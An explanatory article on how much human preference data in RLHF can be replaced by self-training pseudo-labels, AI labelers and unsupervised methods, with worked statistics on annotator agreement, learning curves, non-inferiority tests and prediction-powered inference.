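# How much human preference data self-training and AI-labeled preferences can replace

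## What do human preference labels do, and what can take their place?

During pretraining, large language models learn to predict the next word in very large collections of text. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant, so developers train it further. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the language model (the "policy") until its answers earn high scores from the reward model. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one of several training stages that follow pretraining.

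A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, and a human label is a person's judgment of which answer is better. Human labels take money and time to collect, so developers have tried to use fewer of them. They let the reward model label more pairs itself (pseudo-labels), prompt a separate language model to compare the answers (AI labels), or try to elicit preferences from a pretrained model without any labeled examples. It is hard to establish how many human labels these substitutes save, partly because human judgment also enters the process at other points.

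### One pair, from labeler to policy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow, that they will cycle to the beach, and that he would like tips. One model's summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Another model's summary says he is going on his first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach, and is a bit nervous and excited. Suppose a hired labeler has to pick the summary that better conveys the post to somebody who cannot read it, and picks the second. That pick is the label. It carries one bit of information and doesn't record the labeler's reason. Some interfaces also record how strongly the labeler prefers the winner, but developers often reduce this to a win or loss before training.

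The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects rewards to picks. For a prompt x and answers A and B,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, its probability is 0.88. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book.

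Training maximizes the probability that the formula assigns to the labels people actually gave. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, this amounts to minimizing

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,c) - r(x,d)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The slope of this curve determines how much each label matters. A correct label on a pair that the model already predicts with probability 0.9 pulls on the rewards with a force of 0.1, against 0.5 for a pair at even odds. A wrong label on that same easy pair pulls with a force of 0.9. Confident labels therefore add little when they are right and do a lot of damage when they are wrong, which is awkward for any method that produces its labels by machine and keeps the confident ones.

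Next comes the policy. It writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the summarization work the full reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the policy, π_ref is the model before this stage, and β sets the price of drifting away from it. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. When the researchers optimized harder against an early version of it, labelers at first liked the summaries better and then liked them less, until rewards and human preferences ran in opposite directions.

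No person labels anything at this stage. Ordinary RLHF already extends human labels in this way, by training a reward model on a limited set of human comparisons and then using it to score far more answers than any labeler reads.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. For the penalized objective above, the best possible policy has a known form: it is proportional to π_ref(y|x) multiplied by exp(r(x,y)/β). Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels as soon as one takes the difference between two answers. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that contains the policy alone:

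$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(d \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(d \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO saves a training stage and a good deal of computing. It still needs preference labels.

### Where the substitutes get their information

A label made without a person still has to carry information about what people prefer, and that information must have come from people somewhere.

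Pseudo-labels get their preference information from a smaller set of human-labeled pairs. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) first train a reward model on the labeled pairs. They then use it to pick the preferred answer in each pair from a much larger unlabeled pool, and keep a pair only if the model gives that answer a probability of at least 0.8. They add these pairs to the labeled ones, train again, and repeat. They argue that the threshold is essential because training on every pseudo-label would produce a model no better than the one that made the labels. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the labeled share was a sixteenth of the data, or 43,750 pairs. Another run used no labels, but it started from PairRM, a reward model that had already been trained on preferences.

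The unlabeled pairs bring new topics and new kinds of answers, but no new human judgment. If the first model confidently favors the wrong answer on some class of prompts, its errors enter the next round as training data. *PerSPL* (2026), which makes pseudo-labels for each user separately, limits this by recalibrating the model's confidence on human-labeled examples only and by restarting the reward model from random values before each new round.

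AI labels come from a language model instead of people. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a general-purpose language model receives a description of the task, sometimes a few worked examples, then the prompt and two candidate answers, and finally a cue such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers take the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as its next output and rescale them to sum to one. A typical result is 0.6 and 0.4, so the label can express a degree of preference. The order of the answers can sway the model, especially a smaller one, so the researchers run each pair in both orders and average the results. Training then proceeds as before, and the whole process is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

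A labeling model's information about human preferences comes from its pretraining text, any tuning by its developers, and the instructions in its prompt. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behavior into another. Their labeler, Google's PaLM 2, had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. Many labelers in use today have been trained with RLHF, so their labels carry over information from human labels that someone else paid for earlier.

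The third substitute uses a pretrained model and a statistical criterion, with no labeled examples. Lambert cites a 2024 method by Fränken and colleagues that treats following written principles as a problem of maximizing mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The information about people has to come from the pretraining text, which is full of human approval and disapproval, and from whoever wrote the principles. Optimizing such a criterion may teach the model some regularity in the text other than the one people care about, and without labels nothing in the training would reveal the error.

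### What people supply besides labels

A person can contribute prompts, answers, labels, written principles, and checks of the finished system. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), covers all five. About 40 contractors wrote many of the first prompts, because users of the earlier models rarely submitted instructions. Later prompts came from customers. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked models' answers to another 33,000. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Labelers then compared the finished model with other models. They included a separate group who had produced none of the training data.

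The labels depended on the written instructions. OpenAI asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same person could reasonably label the same pair in opposite ways under the two sets of instructions. By contrast, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

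Developers can replace each of these contributions separately. Models already write most of the answers in preference pairs, and they can also write prompts. Anthropic showed a large model about ten good human queries, had it write similar ones, and added 369,000 of these to 137,000 prompts from its existing dataset. RLHF training was about as efficient with the model-written prompts as with the human ones, though the reward model was still trained on human labels.

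Replacing labels likewise leaves other human input in place, as in the RLAIF experiments. The reward model trained on AI labels alone, but the posts and conversations came from people, Lee and colleagues picked some of the worked examples by hand, and human evaluators judged the final policies. The researchers also compared the AI labeler's choices with human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task to find the best wording for its instructions. Those human labels never entered the training set, but the AI labels would have been worse without them, so anyone claiming a saving has to decide whether to count the human ones.

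### Prices

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from an AI model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At those rates, 50,000 labels cost at least $50,000 from humans and less than $500 from AI. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that human labels cost somewhat more than ten times as much as AI labels, so the difference appears to have grown. Lambert expects it to keep growing, since human labor costs roughly the same from year to year while models get better and cheaper.

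Human preference data costs more in practice than the price per label suggests. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with data arriving in weekly batches over six weeks and the earliest batches often going to waste. Preference data also works best when the answers come from a model closely related to the one being trained, so a developer who changes the model may have to buy new data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%. At a dollar per comparison, going from 32,000 to 64,000 would cost $32,000 for that gain.

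Preference labels are hard to count. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, so they are worth much less than 36 separate judgments. Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise is random error, which averages out as labels accumulate. Bias is error in a consistent direction, which does not average out. The rule is useful as long as "low bias" is read as lower than that of synthetic data, because human labels are biased too. Lambert lists biases that they pass on to models, such as favoring long answers and flattery. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers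 that contained web links, including links that did not work.

### How often people agree with each other

Studies usually grade a substitute by how often it matches human labels. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with one another. Some of the best-known datasets report human agreement on choices between two answers, where random choices would agree about 50% of the time. One of these datasets comes from *Safe RLHF* (2023), whose crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately and, for comparison, as a single overall preference.

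| Source | Whose judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers with researchers, Reddit summaries | 77% |
| | Researchers with each other, Reddit summaries | 73% |
| | Labelers with each other, news summaries | 66.9% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers who produced training data | 72.6% |
| | Labelers who produced none | 77.3% |
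| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.0% |
| | Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.5% |
| | Crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.7% |

Agreement is also limited in other labeling formats. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers chose the best of four texts and agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% to 46% of the time. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), which allowed ties, trained experts and outside annotators gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, so in most of their disagreements one group had a preference and the other called a tie.

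These rates limit how often any labeler, human or machine, can match a random annotator. If a share q of annotators would pick answer A in some pair, two annotators drawn at random agree with probability q² + (1−q)², while a perfect labeler that always sides with the majority matches a random annotator with probability q or 1−q, whichever is larger. If every pair is equally lopsided, an agreement rate of a between annotators implies a ceiling of ½ + √((a−½)/2). If the pairs are instead either unanimous or evenly split, the ceiling is a itself. Other mixtures fall in between. For the news summaries, where agreement was 66.9%, the ceiling is between 67% and 79%. The larger reward model in that study matched labelers on 66.5% of those pairs, about as often as another labeler would, but the agreement rate alone does not show whether that is close to the ceiling or 12 points below it.

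The answer depends on why people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets that record each annotator's judgment. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.268 and 0.389 respectively. After reading samples of the divided pairs, the researchers attributed most of the disagreement to taste or vague prompts. Length contributed in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers contributed in 14% and 24%. Such pairs often have no right label to recover, which moves the ceiling toward the lower end of its range.

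Some of the inconsistency is within a single annotator's ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences (2026)* finds, in two datasets of human scores, that the same annotator often rates very similar prompts and answers at least 15 points apart. The typical annotator does this routinely, so removing a few careless workers would not fix the problem.

The plain Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for this kind of disagreement because it assumes everyone shares one reward function. Liu and colleagues describe a common fix, which multiplies the reward difference by a reliability factor for each annotator. This helps when annotators are careless but does little when careful annotators want different things. Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on both datasets and found that the models favored one answer about as decisively on divided pairs as on pairs where people agreed,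 even when the training data included every annotator's vote. A confidence threshold like those used in self-training would therefore accept many divided pairs, each with a confident pseudo-label for one answer.

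## How is a saving in human labels measured?

Agreement rates describe individual labels, but measuring a saving requires estimating how many human labels would have produced an equally good model without the substitute. This takes extra training runs on human labels alone, at several dataset sizes, which means buying the labels the developer hoped to avoid buying. Researchers therefore often use cheaper measures. Of the five measures in the table, only the label-equivalence ratio expresses the saving as a number of labels.

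| Measure | How to compute it | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-equivalence ratio | Human labels that would reach the same performance alone, divided by human labels used | A learning curve, which plots performance against the number of human labels | The price of the substitute |
| Gap recovered | Gain from the substitute, divided by the gain from labeling everything by hand | One model with the few human labels and one with all of them | The shape of the learning curve between those two models |
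| Agreement with human labels | Share of pairs on which the substitute picks the same answer as a person | A sample of human labels, and no training | Whether the errors are noise or bias, and what they do to the trained model |
| Win rate at an equal number of labels | Train one policy on human labels and another on as many substitute labels, then compare their answers | Two policies and somebody to judge them | Prices, and whether fewer labels would have been enough |
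| Performance at equal cost | Spend the same budget on each kind of label and compare the resulting models | Prices for both kinds of label | What happens at other prices and budgets |

A tie between policies trained on equal numbers of human and AI labels is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose policies on some task stop improving after 10,000 labels, and a study uses 50,000 of each kind. The policies may tie even if the AI labels are much noisier, because both sets are larger than the task requires. Comparing equal numbers of labels also doesn't account for the difference in price.

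When human and synthetic labels are compared at equal budgets, the result depends on the prices assumed. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, assume $1.30 for a human preference sample and about one cent for a synthetic one on helpfulness, so $1,000 buys 769 human samples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. At $10 per human sample, which is within the range Lambert gives, $1,000 would buy 100 human samples.

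### Why the endpoints are not enough

Consider an invented example. A reward model that trains on 44,000 human labels picks the better answer 69% of the time. With all 704,000 available labels it reaches 85%. A self-trained version, with the same 44,000 human labels plus pseudo-labels, reaches 83%. The gap recovered is

$$G = \frac{83-69}{85-69} = 87.5\%$$

Accuracy does not rise in proportion to the number of labels, so we can't conclude that self-training replaced 87.5% of the missing labels. The two learning curves below both fit the endpoints.

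| Human labels | Steady curve | Early-flattening curve |
|---|---|---|
| 44,000 | 69% | 69% |
| 88,000 | 73% | 76% |
| 176,000 | 77% | 83% |
| 352,000 | 81% | 84% |
| 704,000 | 85% | 85% |

The steady curve gains 4 points per doubling. Self-training added 14 points, which is worth 3.5 doublings:

$$N_{\text{eq}} = 44{,}000 \times 2^{14/4} \approx 498{,}000, \qquad \frac{N_{\text{eq}}}{44{,}000} \approx 11$$

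On the early-flattening curve, 176,000 human labels are enough to reach 83%, so the ratio is 4. The endpoints alone don't show which curve applies, and the gap recovered is 87.5% on both. One more training run at 176,000 labels would mostly settle which curve applies, since the two differ by 6 points there.

He and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model recovers 88% of its gap. They mention that training it on a quarter of the labels left little room for further gains, which suggests that performance levels off early as labels are added.

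Even with a complete learning curve, the ratio is uncertain. On a test with 3,000 pairs, an accuracy of 83% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 points. If the curve itself is exact, the ratio is between 9 and 14 on the steady curve. On the early-flattening curve the range is wider, 3.5 to 10, because beyond 176,000 labels each further point takes another doubling of the labels. Ratios are least reliable where human labels have nearly stopped helping, which is also where substitutes tend to look best. If self-training had reached 86%, it would have recovered 106% of the gap, and the ratio would depend on a guess about how the curve continues past 704,000 labels.

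### Published learning curves

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides an early curve, based on seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the labels added 1.1 points of accuracy, so the eightfold increase added only about 3.3 points. Doubling the size of the model added about 1.8 points, as much as tripling the labels would. If a study uses a larger model with its substitute for human labels than in its human-label baseline, the effect of model size could therefore be mistaken for a saving in labels. The shallow slope also makes any ratio sensitive to measurement error, because an error of 1.1 points in accuracy doubles or halves the number of equivalent labels.

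Human comparisons in the millions are too expensive to commission, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, turned to votes on public forums. They took questions from the Stack Exchange sites, picked two answers with different vote totals, and treated the one with more votes as preferred. This gave them about 15 million pairs, on which they trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on separate tests, where lower is better, and the curves differed by the kind of test:

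- On tests that pit a sound answer against one with a planted factual error, or one that is well written but off topic, the loss fell as a power law for every model size. Each doubling of the data cut it by a roughly constant proportion.
- On tests with a checkable right answer, the size of the model mattered. The 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion one improved slightly on some tests and got worse on harder ones, including a set of graduate-level science questions, and the smallest improved on none.
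- On tests of subjective preference, more data did not help at any size. The loss soon leveled off or even rose.

The subjective tests are the closest to what preference labels usually record. Wang and colleagues suspect that style affected the scores on these tests, because their models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while some of the people and AI models behind the test labels favored long, heavily formatted answers. After a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did beat the 7-billion one, but more training data still brought no gain. Style also cannot explain the result on HelpSteer2, a test set with carefully trained annotators, because the adjustment hardly changed the scores there. The researchers do not settle on an explanation.

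Another possible reason is that the voters and the test annotators wanted different things. Forum users vote on answers to technical questions, while the subjective tests mostly concern conversations with an assistant. If so, the flat curve shows that adding votes from one population, up to 15 million, doesn't keep improving predictions about another. It doesn't show that more labels from the test annotators would be useless. The summarization curve, by contrast, was measured on a validation set of the same kind as the training data.

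The point at which more training data stops helping can depend heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues had successive versions of the 72-billion-parameter model choose the best of 256 answers from a smaller chat model, then graded the choices on two benchmarks that use an LLM judge. The choices were best after 600,000 training pairs on AlpacaEval, but kept improving until about 10 million on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard judge is instructed to value concise answers, and the model's choices had been getting shorter. A label-equivalence ratio that is correct for one of these benchmarks would be badly wrong for the other.

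The number of labels a developer already has also matters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on smaller preference datasets, with and without the forum training beforehand. With a 7,000-pair dataset, the forum training raised accuracy on a coding test from 60.8% to 69.3%. With an 800,000-pair dataset, it raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.5%. The datasets differ in more than size, but the forum training seems to help mostly when labels are few, so a saving measured with a small labeled set may mostly disappear with a large one.

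Learning curves can fall before they rise. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human preferences between summaries, and used an LLM judge to compare its output with reference summaries. Before this training, it won 41% of comparisons. It won 20% after 230 human samples and 31% after 3,000, and did not pass 41% until about 6,000. At 12,000 samples it won 53%. The researchers suggest that a small training set first damages a skill the model already has. Two other models, which could barely summarize before training, showed no drop. On Qwen's curve, a win rate of 33% corresponds to both 76 labels and some number between 3,000 and 6,000, so the label-equivalence ratio has no single value there.

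### Showing that a substitute is no worse

Suppose evaluators compare a policy trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, and the AI-label policy wins 46% of 200 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 53%. Because the interval includes 50%, the difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two policies are equally good. The data are also compatible with the AI-label policy losing 60% of comparisons. With fewer comparisons, the interval would be wider and more likely to include 50%, even if the AI-label policy were worse.

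A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before looking at the data, the researchers choose a margin δ, the largest loss they would accept. They start from the assumption that the substitute is worse by at least that much, and the data have to overturn it:

$$H_0: \; p_{\text{substitute}} \le p_{\text{human}} - \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \; p_{\text{substitute}} > p_{\text{human}} - \delta$$

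If researchers would accept a win rate as low as 45% in a head-to-head comparison, the whole confidence interval has to lie above 45% to show non-inferiority. The study with 200 comparisons fails this requirement. A larger study might find a win rate of 47.5% over 2,000 comparisons, with an interval from 45.3% to 49.7%. The AI-label policy would then be significantly worse than the human-label policy, because the whole interval is below 50%, but still non-inferior at the chosen margin, because the whole interval is above 45%.

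The conclusion then depends on the margin, which a learning curve can translate into a number of labels. In the summarization work, doubling the comparisons added 1.1 points of accuracy, so a margin of 1.1 points would be equivalent to accepting the loss of half the human labels. That may be a sensible trade at a hundredth of the price, but a reader told only that the method is "non-inferior" would not know about the trade.

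An equivalence test is stricter than a non-inferiority test because it requires the difference to be within the margin in both directions, so it would reject a substitute that does clearly better than people. For this reason, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) argue in *AltRA-Test* that non-inferiority is better suited to replacement decisions. They recommend equivalence when the goal is to preserve the variety of human opinion, because a labeler that makes a panel more uniform hides some of that variety.

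### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn non-inferiority into a formal rule for replacing annotators. The rule compares the language model with individual people, since people disagree with the majority too. It needs at least three annotators and a random sample of roughly 50 to 100 items. For preference pairs it works as follows:

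1. Have several annotators and the language model label the same pairs.
2. Set one annotator aside. On each pair, compute the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the language model, and the share who agree with the annotator set aside.
3. Count the pairs on which the language model's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and call that proportion ρ_LLM. Count the pairs on which the annotator's share is at least as high, and call that ρ_human. Ties count toward both.
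4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_LLM is greater than ρ_human − ε. The margin ε is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests, since running several tests raises the chance of a false success.
6. Accept the language model if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that on 100 pairs the language model agrees better with the remaining annotators 10 times, the annotator set aside does so 15 times, and they tie on the other 75. Then ρ_LLM is 0.85 and ρ_human is 0.90. The difference is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.05. This is three standard errors below the margin for experts, so the model wins against this annotator under that margin. It is only one standard error below the margin for crowdworkers, so the model does not win under that one. The margin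 represents the cost and effort that the model saves, so it is largest for experts. The rule therefore allows the model the largest shortfall where the human labels were probably the best.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six language models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some way of prompting it. On MT-Bench, where experts compared two conversations with chatbots, the test gave a different picture from plain agreement. GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 66% of the time, but GPT-4o did not pass against any of the three experts, even with a margin of 0.2. Each expert had labeled only about 82 comparisons, and most comparisons had just two labels. With so little data, the test was unlikely to show non-inferiority, so GPT-4o's failure does not prove that it is worse than the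 experts.

Calderon and colleagues expect heavy disagreement among annotators to make the test harder to pass because it adds variance, but it can also make the test too easy when there are only two possible answers. If three annotators and the language model all picked at random on 100 pairs, the model would agree with the remaining two annotators better than the left-out annotator does on about 12 pairs, worse on about 12, and equally well on the rest. With a margin of 0.2, the model would usually pass, even though none of the labels contained any information.

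Omar and colleagues found the same weakness in their successor to the test, which a model that labels at random starts to pass once human agreement is very low. They advise against testing when Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score on the same scale as Cohen's kappa, is below 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, including images, video and speech, score below 0.2. MultiPref, a text dataset, reaches 0.28.

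Their version also drops the requirement that the same few people label the whole sample, which most preference datasets cannot meet. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the language model's label, and recalculates the agreement. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, disagreement rises by less than 10%. With recent models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, and a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. This rose to 95 when each model could use its best prompt, though that number is somewhat inflated if the same items were used to pick the prompt and run the test. The dataset mattered more than the model, so passing on one task is weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

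A model can pass overall but fail for part of the population. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with all annotators pooled, but three of them failed when Omar and colleagues compared them with Latinx annotators alone. Neither test can detect errors that the language model shares with the human annotators.

Both tests also leave a gap for preference training because they evaluate labels without training a model on them. A labeler with a slight preference for long answers could stay within the margin on every comparison with a human annotator, but a reward model trained on 100,000 of its labels would still learn that preference.

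## When can many cheap labels stand in for fewer human ones?

Random errors in AI labels average out, so a developer can make up for them by buying more AI labels, which is often affordable. Consistent errors remain however many AI labels are added, and correcting them usually takes some human labels.

### The cost of random errors

Suppose the goal is to estimate θ, the share of pairs in which people prefer system A to system B. If each label flips with probability e, regardless of what the pair contains, the expected share of labels for A is

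$$p = (1-2e)\,\theta + e$$

A change of one point in θ now moves the labels by only 1−2e points. To recover θ, one subtracts e and divides by 1−2e, which also multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/(1−2e)². The number of noisy labels that carry as much information as one clean label is therefore

$$k = \frac{1}{(1-2e)^2} \times \frac{p(1-p)}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

This is the symmetric case of the formulas in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The second fraction equals 1 when people split evenly between the two systems, and noise does more harm when they mostly favor one.

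| Share of labels flipped | Noisy labels per clean label, θ = 50% | Noisy labels per clean label, θ = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 4 | 9.3 |
| 40% | 25 | 68 |
| 45% | 100 | 276 |

At Lambert's prices, one human label costs as much as 100 or more AI labels. If its errors were random, an AI labeler that is wrong 45% of the time would then break even with human labelers when comparing evenly matched systems. Random noise alone would therefore rarely justify paying for human labels.

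The factor 1/(1−2e)² also applies to training a reward model when the two answers in a pair have about equal rewards. Noise shrinks the reward differences that the reward model learns. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people pick an answer 88% of the time if its true reward is higher by 2. If a quarter of the labels flip, that answer is picked only 69% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.8. The better answer still scores higher, but its advantage is smaller relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the policy changes less.

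### The cost of a constant bias

Now suppose that people prefer the longer answer in exactly half of some group of pairs, while an AI labeler picks it 60% of the time. The bias b is 0.1, and the expected squared error of an estimate from N AI labels is

$$b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first stays at 0.01. With n human labels the expected squared error is 0.25/n, which reaches 0.01 at n = 25. A million AI labels with a 10-point bias therefore estimate this share no better than 25 human labels. They match 100 human labels if the bias is 5 points, and 2,500 if it is 1 point.

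A judge that usually agrees with people can still have a large bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points. If it overstates the weaker model's score and understates the stronger one's, it can reverse the order of two models up to 30 points apart. The best models often differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions a judge would need more than 99% agreement to guarantee the right order.

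They also describe a case in which the ranking reverses completely. Suppose a weak model judges stronger ones on two-choice questions, and the stronger models correctly answer every question that the weak one does. The stronger models then disagree with the judge only where the judge is wrong, so the best of them disagrees most often and gets the lowest grade.

### Using a few human labels to correct many AI labels

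Human labels on a random sample of pairs can measure the AI labeler's bias, which one then subtracts from the result on a much larger set. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. If z is the human label and ẑ the AI label, coded as 1 for system A and 0 for system B, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum \hat z_i}_{\text{AI labels only}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum (z_j - \hat z_j)}_{\text{pairs with both labels}}$$

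Suppose an AI labeler compares a new policy with an old one on 10,000 pairs and picks the new one on 60%. People and the AI labeler both judge another 400 pairs, and they agree on 340. On 42 pairs only the AI labeler picks the new policy, and on 18 only the people do. The AI labeler overstates the new policy's win rate by (42−18)/400, or 6 points, so the corrected estimate falls from 60% to 54%.

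The corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the 400 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the AI would take about 640 human labels. Averaging the corrected estimate with the plain human average, using the weights that minimize the variance, can improve precision further. In the example, the corrected estimate gets a weight of about 0.68, and the result is as precise as about 760 human labels.

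With the best weight and unlimited AI labels, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the AI and human labels. In the example ρ is 0.7, so the variance falls by 49%, and 510 human labels do the work of 1,000. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the human labels, and one of 0.9 saves 81%.

If human and AI labels both split evenly between the two systems, an agreement rate of *a* corresponds to a correlation of 2*a* − 1. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed with one another on 73% of pairs. An AI labeler that agreed with them equally often would have a correlation of 0.46 and save 21% of the human labels. If the researchers split in the same proportion on every pair, even a labeler that always chose the majority's preference would save at most 46%, because it could not predict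 which individuals would dissent.

These savings look small compared with what would be possible if the AI labeler's errors were random. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a labeler that is wrong 15% of the time on evenly matched systems. If a developer knew that these errors were random and how often they occurred, about two AI labels would replace one human label, and the developer would need no further human labels. Prediction-powered inference assumes neither, so it still needs some human labels to measure the AI labeler's bias.

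Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Labels or Preferences?* for a different mix of data, in which people either supply the true answer or pick the better of two AI guesses. If true answers make up a negligible share of the data, the estimate no longer converges to the right value.

The correction also relies on the human-labeled sample being representative. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, prediction-powered inference became biased when the human-labeled sample had a different share of correct answers from the test set, even though the judge's error rates stayed the same. They prefer an older method that estimates the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers separately, then solves for the true score. This method still works under such a shift, but it is less precise. When half the answers are correct, it beats using human labels alone only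 if the judge is right more than 85% of the time. At that accuracy, optimally weighted prediction-powered inference already halves the number of human labels needed. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbots, was accurate enough for the older method to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

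Both methods can fail when a developer measures a judge's errors on one model and applies the correction to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for a single model.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues ask how many human labels any correction of this kind could save when the evaluated model is at least as good as its judge. They assume that:

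- each answer is either right or wrong, and so is the judge's verdict on it;
- people label a random sample;
- the estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels, not the content of the prompts;
- the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

Under these conditions ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so AI labels can at most double the effective number of human labels.

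For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and its judge makes 10 mistakes. At best, the judge catches all 10 bad answers but also rejects 10 good ones, so only half of its rejections are correct. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each human label combined with the judge's labels is as useful as 1.8 human labels alone. If the judge instead accepted 90% of answers at random, it would still agree with the truth 82% of the time and have no average bias, but its labels would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

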